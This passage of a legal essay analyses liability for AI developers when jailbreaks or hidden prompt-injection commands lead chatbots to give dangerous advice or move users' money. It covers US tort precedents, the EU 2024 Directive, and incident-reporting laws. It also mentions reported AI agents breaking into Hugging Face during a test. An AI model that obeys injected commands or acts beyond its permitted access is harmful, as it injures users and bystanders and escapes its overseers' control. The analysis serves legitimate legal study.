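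The claimant also argued that the company should have sold solid tablets, which are harder to poison than capsules. Goettel took this more seriously and recognised that it differed from *Robinson*, the case about the hole in the safety gate, because the complaint was that the capsules themselves had never had a safeguard. He rejected it because tablets were not tamper-proof either, and anybody skilled enough to defeat three seals could have poisoned them too. The company seems to have seen some benefit in the change, since it stopped selling over-the-counter drugs in capsules within a fortnight of the death, according to a newspaper headline cited in the judgment.

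Much of this would help a developer with strong safeguards. It could cite the government testers' findings, as McNeil cited the FDA, and argue that the claimant wants a jailbreak-proof chatbot, which nobody can build. But Goettel was rather quick to conclude that no better packaging existed because none was perfect. The claimant in that case had given him no other evidence. A future claimant could supply some by rerunning the jailbreak with a second filter switched on.

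Goettel's ruling on duty is hard to reconcile with section 449, since the seals were there only to stop poisoners. His reason was mainly practical: he thought that if shops and drug companies had to prevent tampering, they would have to keep almost everything in a supermarket behind the counter. A judge may have a similar fear about chatbots, which can talk about nearly any subject a criminal might want to learn about. A duty that covered only requests the developer has itself decided to refuse would be much easier to contain.

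### Stolen Kias and Hyundais

The case that most resembles a jailbreak is the theft of Hyundai and Kia cars using a trick that spread on social media. The two companies sold millions of cars in the United States between 2011 and 2022 without engine immobilisers, devices that stop a car from starting without the right key. According to Dechert, a law firm, the trouble began in late 2020, when teenagers calling themselves the "Kia Boyz" started posting videos on how to steal the cars. Thieves needed only seconds, according to Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication, and thefts rose from 2021. Some of the thefts harmed strangers. Fortune (2025) mentions a woman whose mother died when a stolen Kia hit her parents' car.

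Cities sued Hyundai and Kia for negligence and public nuisance to recover what the thefts had cost them. The alleged harm from the missing immobilisers came through the thieves' crimes, just as the harm in the stairwell example comes through the subscriber's crime. In June 2025, the Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, held by two votes to one that cities in Ohio and Wisconsin had adequately alleged that the companies owed them a duty of ordinary care and had breached it (Bloomberg Law, *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities' Negligence Claims*, 2025). The full court refused to rehear the case that August (Curley, *Hyundai, Kia Can't Get Rehearing On Cities' Car Theft MDL*, 2025).

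The cities' success was uneven. *Ohio Law Bars Cities' Negligence Claims Against Hyundai, Kia* (Patti, 2025) reports that eight days before the appeal ruling, the trial court held that Ohio's product liability statute barred the negligence claims of five Ohio cities. That ruling was about which kind of claim Ohio law allows, so it does not support the carmakers' argument about thieves, but a claimant who establishes a duty still recovers nothing if a statute bars the claim. For the New York cities, the Ninth Circuit did not decide the question of duty itself. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Seeks New York Court of Appeals' Guidance*, it asked the state's highest court whether carmakers owe cities a duty of reasonable care to design, make and distribute cars in a way that prevents theft. The judges had good reason to ask, since *Robinson* and *Elsroth* are both New York cases.

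Settlements have since disposed of much of the litigation:

- Owners agreed to a class settlement covering more than nine million vehicles. The Ninth Circuit upheld it in January 2026, and Clough (2026), in *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*, put its value at $145 million.
- A coalition of 36 attorneys general settled in December 2025, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025) announced. The companies must fit a free metal sleeve that protects the ignition, which Fortune expected to cost them more than $500 million.
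- Kansas City approved a settlement in September 2026 as part of a nationwide agreement, for an undisclosed sum, according to a local television report quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Kansas City Earns Kia Boyz Payout* (2026).

In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit revived insurers' theft claims against the South Korean parent companies of Kia and Hyundai, which had disputed a California court's jurisdiction over them (Santiago, 2026, *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*).

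The Ninth Circuit's ruling shows that a court can hold a manufacturer to a duty of care over crimes that its product made easy. Neither the ruling nor a settlement proves that the cars were defective, because the appeal judges took the cities' allegations as true and companies settle for many reasons. The reasoning behind section 449 applies much better to these cars than to fertiliser, because theft is an ordinary crime and an immobiliser exists to prevent it.

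The companies, however, had left out immobilisers, which were already standard in the industry. They resembled a developer that puts no filter on its chatbot's answers when its competitors all have one. The case is much weaker authority against a developer whose safeguards match the best available and fail against a new method. One owner at the attorneys general's press conference said that thieves had taken his car nine times, seven of them after an earlier software fix. A developer that patches a jailbreak badly might face similar evidence.

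### Suits over violence after conversations with chatbots

No reported American suit yet closely matches the stairwell example. Most involve allegations that a chatbot encouraged violence. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* describes *Lyons v. OpenAI*, filed in a federal court in California in December 2025. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged and inspired Stein-Erik Solberg to kill his mother and then himself. Plaintiffs in the suits over the Florida State University shooting make a similar allegation.

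Under the Oklahoma test for superseding cause, a later act is independent only if the defendant neither invited it nor could expect it as an ordinary response. A man who already wants to release gas and tricks a chatbot into helping has plainly acted on his own, but the company can't so easily call the attack his independent decision if the chatbot talked him into it. The claimants in *Lyons* may therefore have less trouble with a superseding-cause defence than the neighbour would, even though nobody in that case needed to defeat a safeguard.

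The plaintiffs will still have to show that the conversation helped cause the killing. Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful death claims to depend on causation and on the facts of each case. California's test is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm, which allows for more than one cause. OpenAI could argue that the killer was already ill and would have acted anyway, and the chat logs would be evidence for both sides.

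Because of those logs, foreseeability also works differently than in the fertiliser cases, where ICI knew nothing about the men who bought its product under a false name. A chatbot user may have described his target and plan, in which case whether the company knew depends on whether a person or program was reading the conversation. But if he asked only general questions about chemistry, the company can fairly reply, as OpenAI has in the Florida suits, that it could not have known what he planned.

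California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company built AI without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit concerns AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. The state calls the break-in a foreseeable result. Because the alleged harm came from the agents' own actions and no user manipulated them, OpenAI can't argue that an outsider's crime was a superseding cause.

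### The European rule on third parties

Under the 2024 Directive, the subscriber's crime would not reduce what the developer owes the neighbour. Article 13(1) says liability is "not reduced or disallowed" when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. This rule comes mostly from the 1985 Directive, so a developer would gain little here by launching its chatbot a month earlier under the old law, assuming that law covers chatbots at all. Recital 55 of the 2024 Directive adds the example of a third party "exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability of a product".

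The amount a developer owes can vary greatly by jurisdiction. Suppose the neighbour's injuries are worth $1 million, half for medical bills and lost earnings and half for pain and suffering, and a jury puts 20% of the blame on the developer and 80% on the subscriber. In California, the developer would owe all of the first half and 20% of the second, or $600,000 in total. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, it would owe $200,000. The subscriber, in prison for the gas attack, would owe the rest but is unlikely to have the money. A European court applying Article 13(1) would order the developer to pay the full $1 million. The developer could then try to recover some of it from the subscriber, but would be unlikely to succeed.

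Article 13(1) requires that the defect was a cause of the damage, and developers will focus on that requirement. The Directive does not define causation, so a national court might hold that a deliberate poisoning breaks the link between the weak refusal and the injury. Recital 55 makes this difficult, because its example, in which someone deliberately exploits a vulnerability, could never arise if a deliberate act always broke the link.

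A more promising argument for the developer is that the subscriber would have found the recipe elsewhere. The presumption of causation in Article 10(3) might help the neighbour answer this. It applies where the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, and poisoning is what one would expect from a chatbot that gives out instructions for poison gas. However, recital 47 bases the presumption mainly on similar cases, and the first claimants won't have many to cite. The developer may also rebut the presumption, for instance with the subscriber's search history, if it shows that he had already read the same instructions on a website.

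### Is a jailbreak a "cybersecurity vulnerability"?

Lawyers could argue either way about whether recital 55's example includes a jailbreak. The argument for including it is that a jailbreaker finds a weakness in software and uses it to make the software do what its maker tried to prevent. The argument against, which also applies to the cybersecurity requirements in Article 7, is that the subscriber was using his own account. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act supports both views. It lists inputs designed to make a model err among the weaknesses that makers of high-risk systems must address, but it is concerned with attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which describes the outsider behind a prompt injection much better than a subscriber.

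The neighbour's claim does not depend on classing the jailbreak as a cybersecurity vulnerability. Article 13(1) covers any act of a third party, and the preamble mentions such vulnerabilities only as an example. Once she has shown that the refusal was defective, it makes no difference whether the subscriber "exploited a vulnerability" or just kept asking. The label could help her prove the defect in the first place, because recital 32 allows a court to find a product defective because of a cybersecurity vulnerability. She could also argue, without the label, that the public is entitled to expect a stronger refusal.

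A European claim depends almost entirely on whether the product was defective. An American developer whose design is found defective can still escape liability because of the user's crime. A European developer in the same position has to show that the weakness made no difference, or fall back on the development risk defence. European judges who are uneasy about making a company pay for a poisoner's crime may therefore set a higher threshold for calling the refusal defective, since the Directive gives them no other obvious way to act on that concern.

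### Prompt injection

The man who asked for a summary of cleaning tips has a better claim than either of the people hurt through a jailbreak. He did nothing to the chatbot, and the outsider who hid the command will probably be impossible to find, so the developer is the obvious defendant.

*Elsroth* is an awkward precedent for him because Diane Elsroth was in much the same position. She took an ordinary product in the ordinary way after an unknown criminal had interfered with it. The developer would argue that the outsider poisoned the web page just as the killer poisoned the capsules. But the killer tampered with the capsules after they had left the manufacturer, McNeil, which had no way to inspect them again before she swallowed them. The chatbot, by contrast, read the poisoned page and composed the dangerous advice on the developer's servers, so the developer had a chance to check both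 the page and the answer.

It is also doubtful that the outsider's act was enough in itself to cause the harm, because text that a human reader can't see does nothing until a chatbot obeys it. As for foreseeability, developers already test for prompt injections and publish how many their models resist, so a court would have little trouble finding that an attack of this general type was likely. If the safeguard was negligently weak, section 449 should prevent the developer from using the outsider's crime as a defense. But section 449 wouldn't help the plaintiff if the court, like the one in Goettel, found no duty to frustrate tampering.

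The outsider is a third party under the European rule, and the man's own fault is slight, so Articles 13(1) and 13(2) leave him with most or all of his compensation. His case is also closer than the neighbour's to the example in recital 55. The hard question is again whether the product was defective, and the developer's case is better if its safeguards stop nearly all such attacks and this one was new.

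Many prompt injections will not put anybody in hospital. People now give chatbots access to their email, files and bank cards, and a hidden command might tell the chatbot to send money to a stranger. The Directive covers such losses unevenly:

| What the hidden command makes the chatbot do | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Give advice that leads to an injury | Yes |
| Delete family photographs that have no backup | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
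| Delete files used for work | No |
| Send private emails to a stranger | No, unless it leads to damage of a kind that is covered |
| Transfer money to a thief | No, because the loss is purely financial |

People whose losses aren't covered would have to rely on contract, data protection or ordinary national tort law. American courts are also reluctant to award tort damages for purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan wants them to widen the duty of care so that people can recover for some financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. A case in which a chatbot empties its user's bank account on a stranger's orders seems a good candidate for this wider duty, although the user's bank may refund the money long before a court decides.

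The company that made the model often did not build the product that read the web page. A shop might connect another company's model to its own website and let it read customer reviews, one of which contains a hidden command. If the model was a defective component, an injured customer in Europe could claim the full amount from either company. The model's maker has a defence under Article 11(1)(f) if it proves that the defect came from the design of the shop's product or from the shop's instructions. For example, the maker might show that the shop had switched off a filter, or had fed the reviews to the model as if they were the shop's own commands. The defence would fail if the model obeyed the hidden command even though the shop had connected it as the maker advised.

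## What changes once a jailbreak becomes known

A developer may later receive the exact prompt for a jailbreak that nobody could have found at release. Suppose the invented company releases its chatbot on 1 March 2027, when nobody could realistically have found the method. Researchers report it privately to the company on 1 June and publish it in a paper on 22 June. By 20 July the company has a filter that stops the method, but does not deploy it because the filter also blocks many innocent questions about cleaning. On 10 September a user copies the method from the paper, and the gas injures the neighbour.

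The table shows what the company could still argue if the injury had happened at each stage. This assumes the court asks about the specific jailbreak method rather than the general risk. On Mr Justice Burton's approach in the infected blood case, the development risk defence would have failed before the first report arrived, because the company knew the general risk in March.

| Injury comes after | Still arguable in Europe | Still arguable in the United States |
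|---|---|---|
| Release, 1 March | Nobody could have discovered the weakness | Nobody could have known of the method, at the sale or since |
| Private report, 1 June | Nobody could have discovered it in March, if the court accepts that date | The same about the sale; afterwards, that the company was working on a fix as fast as it reasonably could |
| Publication, 22 June | The same | The same, but the company must explain why it kept answering such questions while anyone could copy the method |
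| Filter ready, 20 July | The same, and that a better version does not by itself make the old one defective | The same about the sale; afterwards, that the filter would have done more harm than good |

American arguments focus on the time of sale because a design claim under the third Restatement depends on the product's condition at that time. Subscriptions complicate this because the company takes a new payment every month. A claimant could argue that it sold the chatbot again in July, August and September, knowing about the jailbreak method each time. That seems a fair description of a hosted service, though a court might treat the later payments as part of one sale.

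Once this company receives the private report, it can no longer claim that it did not actually know about the jailbreak, so the report matters more to it than publication does. Publication mainly affects rivals whose chatbots have the same weakness, and it greatly increases the number of people who can use the method.

A jailbreak can also become discoverable without anyone reporting it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a search technique that the UK's AI Security Institute developed in February 2026 and credits it with making jailbreaks easier to find. Two months later, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Newer tools may find jailbreaks that earlier ones couldn't, so a developer that stops testing at release can't assume that its results still reflect the state of knowledge months later.

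### How fast is fast enough?

Liability is hardest to judge for the weeks between the private report and the filter. The European defence gives a maker no extra time to repair a weakness it has discovered. Negligence law allows a reasonable time, and the Claude Fable 5 episode gives some idea of how quickly a well-resourced company can act. Anthropic received the US government's order at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 and announced the same day that it was disabling the model for every customer. It had a new filter ready by the end of the month.

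Whether Anthropic should have acted sooner is disputed. According to CNAS, the government stepped in when the company did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. An American court weighing risks against benefits would probably agree with Anthropic if the jailbreak unlocks only what weaker models already do. The invented company has a harder case to make, because it could have refused all questions about mixing cleaning products for seven weeks and left the rest of the chatbot running. That would also have turned away some people trying to stay safe.

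The company may also have feared that installing the filter would look like an admission. It had little reason to fear this in Europe, because under recital 35 supplying an update does not in itself show that the previous version was defective. American federal courts exclude evidence of repairs made after an injury if the claimant offers it to prove a defect. That rule doesn't cover a filter that was ready seven weeks before the injury, and the claimant can use the filter as a tested example of what the company could have done.

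### Defects that arise after the sale

Article 11(1)(c) of the European Union's 2024 Directive gives makers a separate defence if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. A jailbreak weakness is normally there from the start, but a developer could argue that the defect arose only in June, when the researchers published the method. A product is defective only if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and the developer would say that the chatbot was safe enough in March because nobody could use the method then.

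Under Article 11(2), the maker cannot argue that the defect arose later if the cause was within its control and was the software itself, an update, a related digital service, a substantial modification or "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety". The invented company ran the chatbot on its own servers and already had the filter, so it could hardly argue that the missing update was beyond its control.

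Article 11(2) is an exception only to Article 11(1)(c), so it does not remove the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) for hosted chatbots. A developer that could not have discovered the weakness may still rely on that defence, although it is unsettled whether discoverability is judged at the sale date or over the period of control.

Still, a claimant might avoid that choice by relying on the missing update. The company will say that nobody could have discovered the defect in March if she describes it as a weak refusal. But if she describes it as the absence of a filter that the company had ready in July, the March date makes little sense, because there was no missing update to discover then. The company could object that she has only renamed the same weakness, but her description has some basis in Article 11(2), which treats a lack of updates as a possible cause of defectiveness.

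Recital 51 explains the rule on updates mainly in terms of cybersecurity vulnerabilities and "evolving cybersecurity risks". A developer might therefore argue that the rule does not cover jailbreaks, but the article itself refers to safety in general.

The same recital adds that the Directive "does not impose any obligation to provide updates or upgrades". The company therefore breaks no rule in the Directive by not adding the filter, and no regulator can use the Directive to make it do so, but it has to pay if the missing filter makes the chatbot defective and somebody gets hurt. It could also avoid further liability by withdrawing the chatbot. The law firm Freshfields, in *Product Risks Today* (2026), calls the result "a de facto obligation to maintain compliance with current safety standards". The firm is more doubtful about procedural duties under the EU's AI Act, such as monitoring a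 system after release, because it thinks a company could fail to monitor properly without the product being unsafe.

### The American duty to warn after the sale

American law approaches the same period mostly through warnings. Section 10 of the third Restatement makes a seller liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have done so, which depends on four conditions:

- the seller has learned, or ought to have learned, that the product is seriously dangerous;
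- the seller can identify the people to warn, and can assume they don't know about the risk;
- a warning can reach them, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

Most states now recognise some duty of this kind. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* quotes *Feldman*, the New Jersey antibiotic case, which extends the duty to what the maker later learned or should have learned.

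A developer whose legal department files a researcher's email about a jailbreak and forgets it would be in much the same position as Textron, the golf car manufacturer in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012). Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in July 2006 when he fell from the back of a Textron golf car at a race weekend. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall had written to Textron, asking it to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently told nobody else in the company. The only relevant warning was on the dashboard, where a person riding on the back would not see it. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire predicted that the state would adopt section 10, and it let the claimants present this evidence at trial, but it had not yet decided whether Textron was liable.

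The chatbot company can reach its subscribers far more easily than Textron could reach people on golf cars, because it has an address for each account and can put a notice on the screen. But like a warning at the time of sale, a notice would help the victim of the prompt injection much more than the neighbour, whom the company could not identify.

Courts do limit the duty to warn after a sale. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018), Minnesota's highest court held that the company whose motor was inside a ventilator had no duty after the sale to warn the ventilator's users of a potential fire hazard. A developer that supplies a model to other businesses might cite that case, particularly if only those businesses know who the users are. American law also generally does not require a maker to tell past customers about better safety devices invented since the sale.

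A duty to warn also does not include a duty to repair. Under section 11 of the same Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically required a recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. A claimant who says the company should have installed the filter would do better to challenge how the company ran the chatbot, which it controlled every day, than to call the missing filter a failure to recall.

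### Recalls and new labels

For cars, a federal statute goes further than the Restatement. An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify the regulator and the owners, and normally has to repair the cars for free. These duties apply even if nobody could have found the defect when the cars left the factory.

Some recalls are already carried out through software updates, much as a chatbot would be fixed. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States by sending them new software to strengthen the checks on whether drivers using Autopilot were paying attention. A few months later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars had kept crashing. A developer that blocks one version of a jailbreak but leaves close variations working should expect to be asked whether its fix was adequate too.

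New information can create a duty to warn, as it does for drug makers. In the United States, the maker of a brand-name drug may strengthen its warnings before the regulator approves the change if it has newly acquired evidence of a risk. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way, and there was evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations. The Supreme Court held that federal approval of the label did not protect the drug's maker, because the company could have strengthened the warning itself.

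A chatbot developer normally needs no regulator's permission to change a filter, so it has less excuse for delay than a drug company. But it has more reports to sort, because it may receive thousands of supposed jailbreaks before anyone is hurt, whereas a drug company can look for a pattern in injuries. Anthropic has proposed to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. If a company makes such a promise, claimants can judge its response against it.

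### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who downloads them can run a private copy. The developer can't install a filter on that copy, read its conversations or ban its user, and may not even know who has a copy. In the invented case, publishing a corrected version in July would not stop somebody from following the method on an old copy in September.

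The legal effect in Europe depends on whether the developer still controls the product, which it does if it can still supply updates. A developer that posts a corrected version on its website arguably has that control, even though it can't make anyone use the new version. Recital 51 would then help the developer, because the rule on missing updates should not apply where installation is beyond the maker's control. If posting a new version does not count as control, the developer's control ended at publication, and the development risk defence depends only on what anyone could have discovered in March.

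Either way, a developer that published its weights has a better defence against the September claim than one that hosts its model. The claimant should therefore focus on the release. A company that knows it can never repair a product has good reason to test it more thoroughly before releasing it, and a court could find that the public is entitled to expect that extra testing. An American court could use similar reasoning to decide whether the company took reasonable care.

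The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption may cover a university group, but giving a model away doesn't by itself make the activity non-commercial. Recital 14 describes open-source software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, change and redistribute it. A company that publishes only weights, or restricts their use, might not qualify. If another business builds an exempt model into a commercial product, that business is liable for the model's defects.

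### When somebody else changes the model

Suppose a small firm downloads the model, retrains it to stop refusing requests and sells the result. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. The neighbour could sue the small firm, and the original developer would argue that the defect arose after the model left its control.

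This break in responsibility is uncertain because, where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial only if the original maker did not foresee it in its first risk assessment. Any maker that competently assessed a published model would foresee that people might strip out its refusals. Under a literal reading, the maker's careful assessment could therefore keep the small firm from becoming a manufacturer, which can't be what the legislators wanted. Recital 39 describes substantial modifications without mentioning what the maker foresaw, which gives a court some support for a more sensible reading.

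The model's licence may also matter. A modification stays within the original maker's control if the maker "authorises or consents to" it, and under Article 11(2) the maker then cannot argue that the defect arose later. A licence that lets anybody modify the model for any purpose looks a lot like consent. The developer would have a stronger argument if its licence forbade removing the safeguards, even if it had no practical way to enforce the ban.

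Article 8(2) does not cover a person who removes a model's refusals at home and uses it only for himself. The neighbour could still sue him for releasing the gas. To hold the developer liable, she would have to show that the model was defective when it was published, perhaps because its refusals were so easy to remove.

### Incident reports as evidence

All these disputes depend on proving who knew what and when. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". These reports could provide useful dated records, but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the three states define the term identically and that three of its four categories require actual harm.

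A jailbreak alone is not an incident under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Two of the bill's four incident categories cover stolen or altered weights and loss of control, if they lead to injury or death. A third covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A successful jailbreak would normally have to fall under the fourth, harm from a "catastrophic risk". This requires a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, and the model must have contributed in one of a few listed ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon. The neighbour's injury is far below that threshold. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, as a recipe for gas from cleaning products probably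 is. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes the same exclusion in Illinois.

Lawmakers had considered wider definitions of a reportable incident. The California State Assembly's analysis records that amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered failures of safeguards and improper use that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that version, a serious jailbreak might have counted before anybody was hurt. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that definition with California's. Mission Local reported that a state official told a hearing that even the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report in California.

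When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York, where the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests, but neither exemption clearly stops a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy in a lawsuit. New York's act gives injured people no right to sue over a breach of the act, and it preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

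Other duties in these laws may produce more evidence about jailbreaks. When large developers release a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside testers were involved. If they redact any of this, they must keep the full version for five years. A claimant could use that version to show what the company knew at release, at least about weapons and cyberattacks.

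For an ordinary jailbreak, the best records will usually be the company's own: the researcher's email, the severity rating that staff gave it, and the date a filter passed its tests. Companies that pay outsiders for jailbreak reports will have many of these records. Anthropic has also committed to notifying the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks, which would leave a dated copy outside the company. Companies may delete conversations sooner. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for Fable customers' data to study jailbreaks, but an injured person may not find a lawyer within 30 days.

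## Reforms that would narrow or widen the defences

Legislators may change the liability rules before many jailbreak cases come to trial. Some recent laws and proposals remove an argument available to developers. Others reword it, shift the burden of proof, or shield companies that meet certain conditions. Few of the drafters seem to have considered jailbreaks, so the effect on a case like the stairwell attack usually depends on general words such as "foreseeable" and "control".

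### California's ban on blaming the AI

AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The legislature wanted to stop companies from claiming that no person or company was responsible because a machine made its own decision.

California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but a developer facing a jailbreak claim doesn't need that argument. It can blame the user who defeated the refusal, or argue that nobody could have known about the weakness. AB 316 leaves both arguments open because it still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer can therefore raise the same two defences in a California court today that it could have raised in 2025.

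AB 316 could matter a little more for a prompt injection. If nobody can find the outsider who planted the hidden command, the developer may be tempted to say that the chatbot chose to obey it. The law bars that argument, but the developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen this type of attack. The same engineer would probably give evidence for both arguments, and the judge would have to tell the jury to consider it only on foreseeability. A sceptic could call the law unnecessary because an AI system is not a legal person, so blaming it would probably have failed anyway.

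### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue AI developers. It defines every AI system as a product, which would settle, at least for claims under the Act, whether a chatbot is a product or a service. It also covers financial loss, so a user whose chatbot followed a stranger's hidden instructions and emptied his bank account could sue, which he can't do under the European Union's 2024 Directive.

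The bill offers four kinds of claim against developers, and the undiscoverability argument fares differently in each:

| Claim | What the injured person must prove, besides causation | Can the developer argue that nobody could have discovered the jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Careless design | Lack of reasonable care, and normally a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Yes |
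| Missing or poor warning | Lack of reasonable care, and that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it | Yes |
| Broken promise | The developer made a factual statement about the product, and the product did not live up to it | No |
| Defective condition | The product was unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use or misuse | Apparently not, unless the misuse itself was unforeseeable |

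For warnings, the bill requires the claimant to disprove the American state-of-the-art argument. She must show that the developer knew of the risk or, "in light of then-existing scientific and technical knowledge, reasonably should have foreseen" it. The bill doesn't specify whether "the risk" means jailbreaks in general or the particular method used, so the parties would argue over this, as they did in the blood and airbag cases.

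The date used to assess the developer's knowledge could help her. Under the bill, a developer is judged on what it knew or should have foreseen when the product "left the developer's control", but a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers never leaves its control. A court might use the release date instead, or it might count what the company knew up to the time of the injury, in which case a method published in June would be a known risk by September.

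The bill's design claim closely follows the third Restatement and covers only foreseeable risks. A claimant need not propose an alternative design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable", but that would rarely be true of a general chatbot. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a commentary by the law firm Leake Andersson, traces the bill partly to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts business-friendly bills for state legislators. That may explain why the bill requires more of claimants than California does.

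The definition of "design" is much less favourable to developers. It includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a company could not argue that an ability it noticed only after release was never part of the design. The definition also includes testing and auditing, which partly addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that a jury thinking about design will overlook poor testing.

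The bill's claim for a defective condition is its hardest part to interpret. Under this claim, the developer is strictly liable even if it "exercised all possible care", and the provision mentions neither knowledge nor an alternative design. On a literal reading, the neighbour could choose this claim, and it would not matter whether the jailbreak was discoverable. The company's only remaining argument would be the weak one that the misuse was unforeseeable.

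A court might hesitate to read the bill that way. If strict liability covered every weak refusal, plaintiffs would have no reason to bring the careless design claim, which requires more proof. The rule on alternative designs also uses the strict claim's phrase "unreasonably dangerous", so a developer could argue that the rule was meant to cover all design claims. The strict claim would then cover only something like a corrupted copy of the model. Congress could settle this point by adding one sentence, and the point probably matters more to jailbreak cases than anything else in the bill.

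The claim for a broken promise could surprise developers. An express warranty includes any material "positive statement" or description about the product. If the invented company had advertised that its chatbot would never explain how to make a poisonous gas, it would be liable when the chatbot did, no matter how hard the jailbreak was to find. A published claim that a filter stops 99% of attacks is safer, because one successful attack does not make it false.

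### The user as a defendant

The AI LEAD Act also gives developers some help in blaming the user. It treats anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes, as a "deployer". A deployer who intentionally misuses the product contrary to its intended use is liable as if he were the developer, if the misuse is "the proximate cause" of the harm. The subscriber who released the gas seems to fit this description, and the company would argue that Congress had assigned liability to him.

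The neighbour can answer with the bill's wording. The developer is liable if the defective condition was "a proximate cause", which allows for other causes. How much she could collect is less clear. Under the bill, a developer and a deployer may be "jointly and severally liable", which normally means that the claimant can recover everything from either of them. But the bill limits this to "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which seems to restrict her to each one's share. If her injuries are worth $1 million and the developer is 20% to blame, it might owe the full $1 million or only $200,000.

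The bill excuses a developer from strict liability for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification, meaning a change the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. As with the similar rule in the 2024 Directive, this excuse would rarely protect developers who publish their models' weights, because a competent developer would anticipate that people will remove the model's refusals.

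### Arguments over the bill, and where it stands

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's press release *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared a harmful AI system to a toy car that breaks and injures a child. The comparison works for a chatbot that gives out dangerous instructions on request, but less well for a jailbreak, where someone has deliberately worked to get around the safeguards. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, which supports the bill, argued more generally that liability makes companies think about safety throughout design and not only after something goes wrong.

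One AI company, Bria AI, also endorsed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Vered Horesh, thought the bill's greatest value lay in "clear, transparent standards for responsible development". But the text contains few such standards. It relies mostly on "reasonable care" and leaves the details to courts.

According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, opponents say that overregulation could stifle innovation, unclear liability could deter start-ups, and existing laws such as Section 230 already provide some protection. The second objection is the strongest, because so much depends on the unclear clause about strict liability. The third is an odd answer to injured people, because Section 230 protects companies from lawsuits.

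The Act could also be unfair to defendants. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a note by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, points out that the Act would apply to suits filed after it became law even if the harm had happened earlier. A developer could therefore lose a case over a chatbot it released under different rules. This concern is greatest for the strict claim and smaller for the careless design claim, since most states already expect reasonable care.

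The bill has made little visible progress. PolicyRisk's legislation-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists it as introduced, the first stage. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list last updated on 3 August, shows only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images posted without consent. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027. Durbin is retiring from the Senate at the same time, so Hawley or another member would have to reintroduce it.

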